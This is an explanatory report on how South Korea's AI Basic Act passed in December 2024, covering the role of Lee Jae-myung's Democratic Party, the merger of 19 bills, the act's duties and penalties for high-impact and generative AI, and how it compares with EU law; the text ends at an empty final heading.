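# Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party and the passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act in December 2024

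## What is the AI Basic Act, and where did Lee Jae-myung stand when it passed?

The AI Basic Act, in full the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Some translators call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, passed it on 26 December 2024. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for it, 1 against and 3 abstained, according to Asia Economy's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. Three weeks earlier, President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and withdrawn it within hours, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. Lee Jae-myung, now president, was then leader of the Democratic Party, the main opposition party and the largest in the Assembly.

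A "basic" or "framework" act in Korean law is an umbrella statute. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI policy, describes this kind of act as a base for further laws and policies. The AI Basic Act provides for a government AI plan every three years, a national committee under the president and a safety institute, and it gives the government a legal basis for supporting the industry. It also puts duties on companies that offer generative AI or "high-impact AI", the act's term for AI in listed fields that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

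### How a bill becomes law

Both the government and individual lawmakers can propose bills. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute, a government bill goes through consultation between ministries, at least 20 days of public notice, a review of any new regulation, and cabinet approval before it reaches the Assembly. A lawmaker's bill skips these steps.

The Assembly's Speaker refers each bill to the standing committee for its field. AI bills go to the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the science committee). A small subcommittee usually does the detailed work on the text, and then the full committee votes.

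Bills from the other committees next go to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee (the judiciary committee), which reviews them before they reach the full Assembly. Formally, it only checks whether a bill conflicts with the constitution or other laws and whether the wording is clear and correct, according to Asia Economy's *The Legislation and Judiciary Committee is the 'Senate'*. But bills can sit there for a long time. In *Gyeoye, Omnidirectional Legislative Domination*, O and Kim counted 116 that had waited more than 60 days during the previous Assembly. The Democratic Party got around the committee by sending some of its priorities, such as a nursing bill, straight to the full Assembly, over the strong objections of Yoon's conservative People Power Party.

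An ordinary bill passes the full Assembly if more than half of all members attend and a majority of those present vote for it. The bill then goes to the government, and the president has 15 days to sign it or return it with objections. The Assembly can override such a veto with two thirds of the votes cast. Publication in the official gazette completes the process.

The AI Basic Act advanced fairly quickly. The subcommittee passed it on 21 November 2024, the science committee on 26 November and the judiciary committee on 17 December. Andrews reported in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* that it reached the government on 10 January 2025. Because Yoon had been impeached, an acting president had to decide whether to sign or veto it.

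The Assembly voted on a committee alternative, a single bill that a committee can write to replace several pending bills on one subject. The original bills go no further, and the new one carries the committee's name instead of any sponsor's. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, records that the science committee unanimously approved one bill combining 19. Members who voted for it accepted a compromise, so their votes do not show which of the 19 versions they would have preferred. Evidence of what a party wanted has to come from the original bills and from what its people said about them.

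### What the Democratic Party could do alone

The Assembly that passed the act was elected in April 2024. The Democratic Party won 175 of the 300 seats, including 14 through a satellite party, and the People Power Party won 108, according to *South Korea's 2024 General Election* (2024), an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller party more progressive than the Democrats, won 12.

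With every member present, an ordinary bill needs 151 votes. The Democratic Party could therefore pass an AI law without votes from Yoon's People Power Party, and it could defeat any AI law it disliked. It lacked the 180 seats needed to end a filibuster or move a bill past a committee that was stalling it, and could reach that number only with the Rebuilding Korea Party's help. It also lacked the 200 needed to override a veto or impeach a president. The People Power Party's 108 members could prevent both as long as they voted together.

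So neither side could easily pass an AI law alone. A bill written only by the Democrats risked Yoon's veto, and a government bill could not pass without Democratic votes. Lee's party therefore could have blocked the AI Basic Act, but it let the act pass.

### What Lee controlled and what he left to others

Lee was party leader and the member for Incheon Gyeyang B, a district west of Seoul. As a lawmaker he had one vote and the right to propose bills, like any other member. His power came mainly from leading the Democratic Party, whose leader chairs its supreme council, speaks for it in public, appoints its policy chief and has a large say in choosing its election candidates.

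Other people do much of the legislative work. The party's lawmakers elect a floor leader, who negotiates the Assembly's agenda with the other parties and directs tactics in the chamber. The policy chief decides the party's position on bills and negotiates them with the other side's policy chief. Committee members work on the text of the bills.

The AI bill followed this pattern. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* reports that the two parties' policy chiefs agreed on it on 13 November 2024, eight days before the subcommittee passed it. At the same sitting, the subcommittee approved the repeal of an unpopular law on mobile phone subsidies. The article notes that Lee had raised the repeal himself but mentions no similar intervention on AI. One news story is thin evidence that Lee was indifferent, and he could have steered his policy chief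 in private. Still, his position as party leader proves only that he could have blocked the act, so any claim that he shaped it needs separate evidence.

### The bill that failed

The 2024 act was a second attempt, and accounts disagree about when the first one began. The Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the day of the vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), dates the start to July 2020. Asia Economy dates the bill to December 2022. Park and colleagues list two AI bills from the autumn of 2019, including one from Kim Kyung-jin, an independent lawmaker, to promote the AI industry. Andrews wrongly says the previous Assembly sat from 2021 to 2023; it sat from May 2020 to May 2024.

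The other dates refer to different bills, and July 2020 is the better starting date for the effort as a whole. The 2019 bills lapsed when that Assembly's term ended in May 2020, and they have no direct link to what followed. On 13 July 2020, a member of the next Assembly filed the first of seven bills that the science committee's subcommittee later merged. The last was filed in December 2022, and the software industry group BSA (2023) understood it to be the basis for the merged text.

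Park So-young's *인공지능의 공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식(FATE)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점* (2023), a brief for the Assembly's research service, lists the seven sponsors. All but one belonged to the Democratic Party when they filed.

| Date filed | Sponsor | Party at the time | Subject in the bill's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | Lee Sang-min | Democratic Party | AI research, industry promotion and ethical responsibility |
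| 3 September 2020 | Yang Hyang-ja | Democratic Party | Promotion of the AI industry |
| 29 October 2020 | Min Hyung-bae | Democratic Party | AI technology |
| 1 July 2021 | Jung Pil-mo | Democratic Party | Promotion of AI and a foundation of trust |
| 19 July 2021 | Lee Yong-bin | Democratic Party | Artificial intelligence |
| 24 November 2021 | Yoon Young-chan | Democratic Party | Algorithms and AI |
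| 7 December 2022 | Yoon Doo-hyun | People Power Party | Promotion of the AI industry and securing trust |

Lee Jae-myung had no part in the six Democratic bills as a lawmaker. He entered the Assembly in June 2022, after his colleagues had filed all six, and became party leader that August.

The Democratic sponsors disagreed about regulation. Park and colleagues compare two of their bills from 2021. Nearly three quarters of Lee Yong-bin's bill dealt with developing and using AI. Under it, developers had to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy, but faced no penalty if they failed. Yoon Young-chan's bill, four months later, was much closer to the European Union's AI Act. It set legal duties for developers and operators, gave users rights, and defined seven categories of "high-risk AI", including hiring, loan ratings, biometric identification, criminal investigation and border control.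 Both bills followed the national outcry over Lee Luda, a chatbot launched in December 2020 that made abusive remarks and used private messages. Park and colleagues interpret the differences between the bills as a sign of how far views on AI governance had diverged since then.

Yoon Doo-hyun's bill of December 2022 was less strict than Yoon Young-chan's. It kept the high-risk category but required little of operators beyond telling users that such a system was in use and taking steps to make it trustworthy. It also stated a principle that became central to the dispute, "permit first, regulate later". The law firm Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023) describes the clause as letting companies research AI and launch AI services freely, with the state regulating only where a problem arose.

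The principle that Yoon Doo-hyun brought into AI legislation was already government practice, and conservatives had not invented it. Park and colleagues trace the wording to Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulation, a general law on how the state makes rules for business. The article dates from the presidency of Moon Jae-in, a Democrat. Moon's government also based its 2019 AI strategy on self-regulation by companies, and its 2020 ethical standards included the aim of avoiding constraints on research and industrial growth.

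In February 2023 the subcommittee merged the seven bills and passed the result, including the clause. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry* dates this to 14 February but attributes it to the full science committee. The research service's brief, written within the Assembly, attributes it to the subcommittee. The difference is important because the merged bill never got past the subcommittee.

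Park and colleagues write that industry objected to the requirements for high-risk AI, while civil society groups objected to the permissive clause. Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, criticized the bill in an article for APC, an international network of such groups. He wrote that it contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control the risks of AI, and no remedy for people harmed by an AI system. The claim about obligations and penalties looks overstated, since Digital Policy Alert's summary of the merged bill mentions requirements for certain systems. The complaint about remedies is harder to check. Park and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Assembly had still not published the text, so much of the public argument was about a bill that few people outside the committee could read.

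Lawmakers meanwhile kept filing stricter proposals. One 2023 bill widened the duties of high-risk operators. Another would have made it a crime to develop or use prohibited kinds of AI. It too referred to "permit first, regulate later", which Park and colleagues found hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill.

Six of the merged bill's seven source bills came from the Democrats, and the subcommittee's approval suggests that the party's members there were at least willing to let the bill through with the clause included. Park and colleagues, Oh and Asia Economy all describe a fight between industry and civic groups, and they do not report one between the parties. CSIS puts the opposition's share of seats in that Assembly at about 60 percent, so a determined Democratic Party could probably have moved the bill along. Lee led the party throughout the 15 months in which the bill stalled. Most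 likely, the Democrats neither blocked the bill nor cared enough to push it forward, but this is an inference from the numbers, and no Democratic leader is on record as saying so.

The bill lapsed automatically when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024. In *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*, Asia Economy reported that only one of the seven sponsors, Min Hyung-bae, had won a seat in the new Assembly, and expected the dispute over the clause to start again there.

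## What did Lee and his party want from an AI law?

Lee often spoke about AI between August 2024, when the Democratic Party re-elected him as leader, and the spring of 2025. He talked about investment, chips, electricity and the ownership of profits. He appears to have made no public statement about the AI bill itself in those months, and he said very little about regulating AI. His party's lawmakers left a fuller record because they wrote bills, which varied widely in strictness.

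### What Lee said before the vote

In September 2024 Lee met Han Dong-hoon, then leader of the People Power Party, in the first such talks between the two parties' leaders in 11 years. They announced an eight-point agreement that included promises to support the chip and AI industry and power infrastructure, and to fight deepfake sex crimes. A Korea JoongAng Daily editorial on the agreement, *The normalization of politics begins at last* (2024), did not list a general AI law among its points.

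The deepfake promise was the first to produce results. On 26 September the Assembly passed a law that sets the same penalties for distributing fake videos as for illegal filming, according to *Deadlock Between Ruling and Opposition Parties on 'Controversial Bills'* in The Asia Business Daily, the English edition of Asia Economy. Lee's agreement with Han on deepfakes is the closest he is known to have come to endorsing AI regulation before the December vote. It concerned people who misuse the technology, not the duties of companies that develop it.

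On 4 November Lee attended the SK AI Summit, a conference run by SK Group, the conglomerate behind the chipmaker SK Hynix, where his party co-hosted a round table with SK. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Meets SK Chairman Chey Tae-won to Discuss Proposals* reports that an SK executive told him AI had become a race against time, and that Lee answered that Korea would be "completely ruined" if it fell behind by even half a step. Afterwards he told reporters that legislation to support the industry needed review, and that bureaucrats often become obstacles because they are far removed from the field. On how to build an AI "ecosystem", he said the ecosystem would ultimately have to solve the problem on its own.

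This is the closest Lee is known to have come to commenting on AI legislation before the vote. He was talking about support for companies, 17 days before the subcommittee passed the bill. Two months earlier, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, had visited him on behalf of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry to ask for AI support and changes to business regulation. Chey made a similar request to Han on 5 September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Handonghun "Both Parties Support Semiconductors"*. Lee was speaking at a business event that his own party co-hosted, which gave him good reason to sound friendly to business and probably shaped what he said. His remarks are therefore weak evidence of a considered position on regulation.

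### Lee's plan for sharing the profits

Lee made most of his statements about AI in February and March 2025, after the act had passed and when an early presidential election was a real possibility. The Korea Times' *Main opposition leader proposes political reforms to gain support* describes his February speech to the Assembly as an appeal to the political center. He named AI among several priority industries and proposed training up to 100,000 AI developers. He also argued that higher productivity from AI should shorten the working week, first to four and a half days and then to four.

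Lee set out the larger idea on 2 March, in a video discussion that his party's research institute held with AI experts. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges..."* reports his argument that AI will raise productivity enormously, but that most people will see little of the gain if private companies own all of it. He wanted the state or a national fund to invest in AI and keep a share. His example was a Korean equivalent of Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips. If the public held 30 percent of such a company, he said, the country might not have to rely so much on taxes. The income would help pay for what he calls a "basic society", in which the community guarantees everyone's basic living. He also wanted all citizens to be able to use generative AI for free.

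Lee complained to the experts about regulation, though of a different kind. He said that researchers spend a tremendous amount of time attaching receipts and that officials worried about waste expect every project to succeed. He asked whether enough advanced chips would let Korea match DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and what else the government should do. In the newspaper's account, he did not bring up safety rules or the new act.

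Five days later the party launched an AI Powerhouse Committee, chaired by Lee, to develop AI policy and promote the industry. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party AI Power Committee Launched... First Step to Hear Industry Opinions*, the vice chairs included the chief executives of two AI companies, and people from Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom took part in the first discussion. Another vice chair was Chung Dong-young, a lawmaker who had led the party's earlier AI Promotion Task Force and sponsored one of the 19 bills. He called for at least 3.2 trillion won of AI investment in a supplementary budget.

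Regulation came up on 22 March, when Lee spoke publicly with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Lee said that a few companies would very likely monopolize the gains from AI, and asked how society could overcome this. Harari suggested, among other things, that governments regulate algorithms and ban "counterfeit humans". Lee replied that he had thought President Yoon was a fake human. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung Met Yuval Harari* records this joke but no answer from Lee on regulation.

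The danger Lee described most often was economic, and his remedy was for the public to own part of the companies. He might also have wanted strict safety rules, or he might have worried that they would shrink the profits he hoped to share, but he did not say which. He also made this case only after the act had passed, so it does not show what he wanted from the text in 2024.

Han's public position was fairly close to Lee's. *AI plans emerge as central theme in South Korean politics* (Kim, 2025) reports that Han, by then the former People Power Party leader, wanted more investment in AI and hoped to use the resulting growth to expand welfare. He said politicians should address fears about deepfake sex crimes and job losses. Lee spoke more about inequality and went further on public ownership. Neither man's remarks suggest that they disagreed about rules for AI developers.

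### How the parties negotiated the bill

In early August 2024, shortly before the Democrats re-elected Lee, the two parties' policy chiefs, Jin Sung-joon of the Democratic Party and Kim Sang-hoon of the People Power Party, reviewed about 50 Democratic bills and identified several that both sides could support. Michael Lee's report for the Korea JoongAng Daily, *Rival parties agree to cooperate on livelihood bills* (2024), does not mention AI among them. Lee and Han then agreed in September to set up a joint council on pledges that both parties had made.

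The AI bill was still stalled on 26 September, when the Assembly passed 83 uncontested bills, even though both parties had filed similar versions of it. The Asia Business Daily listed it among several economic bills that the parties should have settled quickly because their differences were fairly small.

The council started work on 28 October. The Asia Business Daily's *[Photo] Launch of Ruling and Opposition Parties' Livelihood Consultative Body* lists AI and semiconductors among the council's subjects, along with the power grid, small businesses, the low birth rate and a tax on investment gains, and its headline names "Semiconductor and AI Support" as a priority. The four negotiators at the launch were the parties' policy chiefs and senior deputy floor leaders. One of them, Bae Jun-young of the People Power Party, had sponsored an AI bill.

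On 13 November the policy chiefs went through about 70 bills. Asia Economy later wrote that they had agreed on the AI Basic Act that day, but its own report from 13 November, The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Reach Consensus on Passing Over 70 Livelihood Bills*, says they classed the AI bill as "partially acceptable", along with a semiconductor industry bill and several others. Jin said that the parties still disagreed on some points but could accept more than they disputed, and that committees should review these bills first. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ruling, opposition parties agree to raise deposit protection limit* counts six bills on which the two sides had no disagreement. The Asia Business Daily's list of six bills that the parties planned to pass includes higher deposit insurance and tougher rules for moneylenders, but not the AI bill.

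The report from 13 November is the better evidence because it quotes both men. They agreed that day to move the AI bill forward quickly, although part of its content was still in dispute. The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties in Final Negotiation on Semiconductor Special Act* reports that they included the bill in a list of more than 110 agreed bills only on 24 December.

A Korean party can also adopt a bill as its official line, and its lawmakers are then expected to support it. There is no known record of the Democratic Party doing this for any AI bill. Jin's statements show only that the leadership was willing to pass a law of this kind.

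### Who wrote the bills

The Democratic Party had no party line on an AI law, and its members proposed their own bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) sorts the 19 bills by lead sponsor: five from the People Power Party, 12 from the opposition and two from both sides. Eleven of the 12 opposition sponsors were Democrats, and the other was Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party. Lee Jae-myung was not a lead sponsor of any of the 19. Cho Seung-lae, his party's senior spokesperson, who had accompanied him to the SK meeting, sponsored one of the two cross-party bills.

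Reporters tended to describe a simple split between the parties. *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (The Korea Times, 2024) reported that the People Power Party put industrial promotion first, while the Democratic Party focused more on safety regulation. There were ten bills when the science committee held that hearing on 24 September.

The speakers at the hearing fitted that division more closely than the bills did. Bae Kyung-hoon of LG's AI research institute wanted a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could amend later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, asked for exceptions to help AI developers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. One exception would let them train models on copyrighted works without prior consent and pay compensation afterwards. Yoo Seung-ik of Handong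 University, who was also deputy director of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said the bills contained too little regulation. He wanted the law to specify who had to comply and where people could complain. In the newspaper's account, Choi Min-hee, the Democrat who chaired the committee, took no side and urged members to combine the bills.

Four civil society groups published a closer comparison on 31 October: the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. Their review, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), covers 11 bills, seven from the Democratic Party and four from the People Power Party. It does not cover four other Democratic bills among the eventual 19. The groups were campaigning for a stricter law, so their judgments that a clause is too weak should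 be treated with some caution. Their account of which bill contained which clause is more dependable, and they often cite the article number.

| Sponsor | Party | Bans some uses of AI | Gives users specific rights | Requires notices or labels for generative AI | Includes "permit first, regulate later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon Chil-seung | Democratic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hwang Hee | Democratic | No | Yes | No | No |
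| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cho In-cheol | Democratic | No | No | No | No |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | No | No | No | Yes |
| Min Hyung-bae | Democratic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Han Min-soo | Democratic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | No | No | Yes | No |
| Jeong Jeom-sig | People Power | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bae Jun-young | People Power | No | No | Yes | No |
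| Kim Sung-won | People Power | No | No | No | Yes |

### Bans and rights

Only Kwon Chil-seung's bill had a category of prohibited AI, with penalties for violations. It left the list of prohibited uses to a government decree but set out the exceptions itself, which the groups considered very broad. It also left the types of high-risk AI to decree. The bill could therefore have turned out very strict or had almost no effect, depending on the decrees, which in late 2024 Yoon's government would have written.

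Under Hwang Hee's more specific bill, users of high-risk AI could demand an explanation, object to the product or service, or refuse it. Companies had to tell users that they were dealing with high-risk AI and had these rights. Users could also request relevant records and, if the company refused, ask for an order to hand them over. Developers had to assess risks, keep records and strengthen cybersecurity, while businesses using their systems had to monitor them during use. Hwang's list of high-risk uses included criminal prosecution, immigration and asylum, which most of the other bills left out.

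The groups approved of much of this but noticed that Hwang's rights belonged to "users", which would not necessarily include every affected person, meaning someone subject to a system's decision, who may never use the system. If software decides whether someone qualifies for welfare, for example, the user might be the public agency, and it is unclear whether the applicant would count as one too.

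Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party had a similar concern. She proposed replacing the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI" so that the law would consider affected persons as well as users. In The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, she gave the example of a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a voice model. But she defended leaving prohibited AI out of the act, saying "You cannot regulate imagination." Her party was to the left of the Democrats, so support for bans did not simply increase further to the left.

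### Bills that mixed strict and lenient clauses

Kim Woo-young's bill is the hardest to classify. It was the only one of the 11 to define general-purpose models, which can serve as the base for many different applications. It would have required companies responsible for high-risk general-purpose models to report information about their training data, safety test results and cybersecurity measures. It also included "permit first, regulate later", the principle that had caused so much trouble in the previous Assembly. The groups strongly opposed its return and said that lawmakers had already removed it once after civil society objected. The two parts of the bill are compatible, though, because a government can let companies release models freely and still require them to report on the riskiest ones.

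Cho In-cheol combined an emergency stop function for AI products with exemptions that would let companies test new products outside the normal rules. The groups liked the emergency stop but wanted it to apply to high-risk AI. They doubted the exemptions were necessary because another law on information technology already allowed them.

Lee Hoon-ki's bill introduced impact assessments, which examine how an AI system may affect people. It only required companies to "endeavor" to carry them out, and it left the method to a decree. The groups wanted the law to make assessments compulsory for businesses using high-risk AI, as the National Human Rights Commission had recommended.

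### How the People Power Party's bills compared

Jeong Jeom-sig's bill included a duty to ensure the safety of generative AI, which the groups found in none of the other ten bills. His bill and Ahn Cheol-soo's also provided for an AI safety institute, while none of the seven Democratic bills did.

The bill from Ahn, a conservative, was also stricter in other ways than those of most Democrats, including Cho In-cheol and Min Hyung-bae. Its high-risk category included credit ratings and the analysis of biometric data in general, such as faces and fingerprints. Most of the other bills covered biometric data only in criminal investigations and arrests. Ahn, Kwon and Hwang were the only sponsors to include both non-discrimination and transparency in their bills' basic principles.

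The Korea Times was partly right, since the ban and the fullest set of user rights came from Democrats. But among the Democratic bills in the review, each appeared in only one member's bill. Eight of the 11 bills, five Democratic and three from the People Power Party, had similar lists of high-risk uses and nearly the same duties for companies, such as managing risks, keeping documents and providing human oversight. This overlap suggests that the sponsors worked from a common model, perhaps the bill that had lapsed in May.

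The parties also overlapped on who should be in charge. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer quoted by Andrews, said much of the debate in the new Assembly was about which government body would oversee enforcement. Yet under all 11 bills, the science ministry would take the lead. The civil society groups objected that the ministry cared mainly about promoting the industry, and asked for an independent regulator. The sponsors disagreed over whether a national AI committee should answer to the president or the prime minister, with members of both parties on each side.

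None of the 11 bills set a penalty for companies that neglected their duties on high-risk AI. Three Democrats, Cho In-cheol, Han Min-soo and Kim Woo-young, proposed letting the science minister recommend that a company comply. The science ministry argued that penalties first required a social consensus. The four groups responded by asking whether the rest of the law did not also require a consensus.

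## What did the merger of 19 bills produce, and how strictly does it regulate AI?

The merged act mainly promotes the AI industry. It doesn't ban any uses of AI, gives companies a limited set of duties, and caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000). The science ministry set many of the details that determine how strict the act is in rules it wrote after Lee became president.

### What the committee kept and dropped

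Democrats led 12 of the 19 bills, including one of the two cross-party bills. The People Power Party led six, including the other cross-party bill, which was led by Lee In-seon. Shin & Kim's list of sponsors includes Choi Min-hee, the science committee's Democratic chair.

The subcommittee approved the merged text on 21 November 2024, and the full committee approved it unanimously on 26 November. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, count just two subcommittee meetings on the merger. Their report comes from Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, two of the groups that had campaigned for a stricter law.

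The same report describes Jeong Jeom-sig's bill, which every People Power Party member signed, as in effect the government's own. It finds the merged text somewhat better than Jeong's bill but not very different from the text that lapsed in May. Six of the seven bills behind that lapsed text were Democratic, so these findings do not make the act a conservative law.

Three of the stricter Democratic proposals did not survive:

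- **Prohibited AI.** Kwon Chil-seung's category disappeared. According to Chang and colleagues, the government argued that only the EU had such bans and that they could hold back the industry.
- **Rights and remedies.** The act defines affected persons and lets them report violations. Article 3 also states, as a principle, that they should be able to get a meaningful explanation of an AI decision where this is technically and reasonably possible. But it contains no procedure for obtaining one, and no equivalent of Hwang Hee's rights to object or refuse.
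- **Disclosure of training data.** Kim Woo-young's reporting duties for general-purpose models are missing. Companies offering high-impact AI only have to include an overview of the training data in their plans for explaining the system.

The committee also dropped the "permit first, regulate later" principle, which Kim Woo-young and Kim Sung-won had proposed. It adopted Lee Hae-min's term "high-impact AI", added the assessment of school pupils to the list of high-impact uses, and exempted AI used only for defense or national security.

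The act has stronger enforcement than the 11 bills the civil society groups had reviewed, which had no penalties for neglecting the duties on high-risk AI. The act lets the ministry investigate, order a company to stop or correct a violation, and fine it for disobeying.

### What counts as high-impact AI

*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists ten fields: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of pupils. The government can add others by decree.

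Use in one of these fields does not by itself make an AI system high-impact. Under the ministry's test, which the lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains in the newspaper column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), the company must also consider how serious and frequent the possible harm is, how many people it could reach, and how much control a human really has. Software that corrects spelling in a job application would probably not count as high-impact, but software that ranks the applicants probably would, even if a manager simply approves the ranking.

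### The duties and their penalties

Most of the duties fall on "AI business operators". These are either developers, which make AI and provide it to others, or companies that use a developer's AI to offer a product or service. Someone who only receives the product or service is a user and has no duties.

| Article | Duty | What happens if a company fails |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI | Fine |
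| 31(2) and (3) | Label the output of generative AI, including realistic fakes | Corrective order, then a fine if ignored |
| 32 | Assess and reduce the risks of very large models, and report the results to the ministry | Corrective order, then a fine if ignored |
| 33 | Check before launch whether the AI is high-impact | No direct fine |
| 34 | Manage the risks of high-impact AI, explain it, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Corrective order, then a fine if ignored |
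| 35 | Make an effort to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights | No penalty |
| 36 | Appoint an agent in South Korea, if the company is foreign and large enough | Fine |

Article 40 covers investigations and corrective orders, and Article 43 sets the maximum fine of 30 million won. How the ministry can enforce Article 33 is less clear. Shin & Kim's 2024 summary does not list it among the duties the ministry can investigate, but Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) groups it with duties that can lead to a corrective order.

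The update also explains the enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the act's details. A company can mark ordinary output with either a visible label or a machine-readable watermark, but deepfakes must carry a label that people can clearly recognize. No notice or label is necessary if the use of AI is obvious or if a company uses the AI only for internal work.

Article 32 covers only models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, use the most advanced technology, and could widely affect basic rights. Article 36 requires foreign companies to appoint an agent if they have annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or more than a million daily users in Korea. A smaller foreign company must also appoint one if the ministry has fined it for ignoring a corrective order.

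### Example: a firm that screens job applicants

Suppose a recruitment firm scores job applicants for other employers, using software it bought from a developer. Hiring is on the list of high-impact fields and the scores decide who gets an interview, so the firm should conclude under Article 33 that it is offering high-impact AI. It should also keep a record of how it reached that conclusion.

The ministry can fine the firm directly if it does not tell its users that AI does the scoring. But "users" here most naturally means the employers who buy the service, so the firm could probably comply without telling applicants.

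If the firm has no risk plan and nobody supervises the software, the ministry must investigate and issue a corrective order before it can fine the firm. The firm pays nothing if it obeys the order. The same applies if the software writes a report on each applicant and the firm fails to label the reports as AI-generated. The firm faces no penalty for failing to assess how the software affects applicants' rights.

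So the act punishes a missing notice more directly than missing human oversight, although poor oversight could do applicants far more harm.

A rejected applicant can complain to the ministry, which may lead to an investigation, but the act gives the applicant no right to compensation or a new decision. Chang and colleagues point out that under the Personal Information Protection Act, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation. These protections may not apply if an employee makes the final decision.

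The case is harder if an employer builds the software itself and screens only its own applicants. In Kim Dong-won's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), a news report on a November 2026 seminar, the lawyer Kang Ji-won describes the same problem with a bank that uses its own AI to assess loans. The bank could argue that it has no duties under the act because it provides loans, not AI. Kang did not say this argument is correct, but wanted the law to rule it out. Lee Geun-woo seems to assume that such companies do have duties, since his example of a company in a high-impact field is a car parts maker that uses AI to select its staff.

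### How the act compares with EU law

The EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI, including systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. South Korea's act has no list of banned uses. A Korean company may use AI to judge how nervous an applicant looks in an interview, as long as it meets any duties that apply to high-impact AI.

The EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating a ban. For a company with a turnover of 10 trillion won, 7 percent would be 700 billion won, more than 23,000 times the Korean maximum of 30 million won. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) argues in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that 30 million won would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies.

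The EU's 7 percent limit on fines applies only to banned uses, so it makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is for ordinary companies. For a company that neglects its duties on high-risk hiring software, the EU maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, which is still far more than a Korean company would pay.

South Korea's duties on hiring software took effect in January 2026, while the EU has postponed its rules on hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, as the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook notes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026).

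### Too weak or too strict?

Civil society groups thought the act was too weak and that the Assembly had passed it too quickly. In an article for APC, Oh Byoung-il of Jinbonet asked how job seekers could find out that recruitment software was biased, and what they could then do about it. According to Oh, industry and the government answered that AI was still at an early stage, so promotion should come first and regulation could follow gradually. He objected that public institutions and companies were already using such software.

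The groups had also written their own bill. Kim Nam-geun, a Democratic lawmaker, presented it to the Assembly as a petition on the groups' behalf on 3 December 2024. The science committee had finished its work a week earlier, so the petition came too late to affect the merger.

Businesses made the opposite complaint. In March 2025, Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reported that companies and academics considered the act vague and more focused on regulating AI than promoting it. On 25 February, the Korean AI Law Society had formed a committee of 65 experts to study amendments, including to the act's scope, duties and sanctions. The society's president, law professor Choi Kyung-jin, had asked the Assembly in September 2024 for exceptions for AI developers.

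*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank ITIF, likewise criticized the act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI startups, which Seungmin Helen Lee cites, 98 percent said they were not ready to comply with the act.

A senior official at the science ministry told Asia Economy that, because AI was developing so quickly, the government had decided to enact the law first and improve it later through amendments or decrees. The official promised to listen to both industry and civic groups. This plan reasonably addressed the complaint that terms such as "high-impact AI" were vague, because a decree can define them. It did less for the groups that wanted bans and new rights, which would need another act of the Assembly.

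Both criticisms can be true. A company can spend a lot of money finding out whether the act applies to it, even though the fine is small, and an applicant can still be left unprotected. The businesses' strongest argument is about uncertainty. Their comparison with Europe is much weaker, since the EU's bans and large fines have no Korean equivalent. Yang Seung-yeop's *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), a study for a state research institute, similarly finds that the act combines European protection of rights with an American emphasis on industry, and leans toward industry.

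### The decree and the grace period

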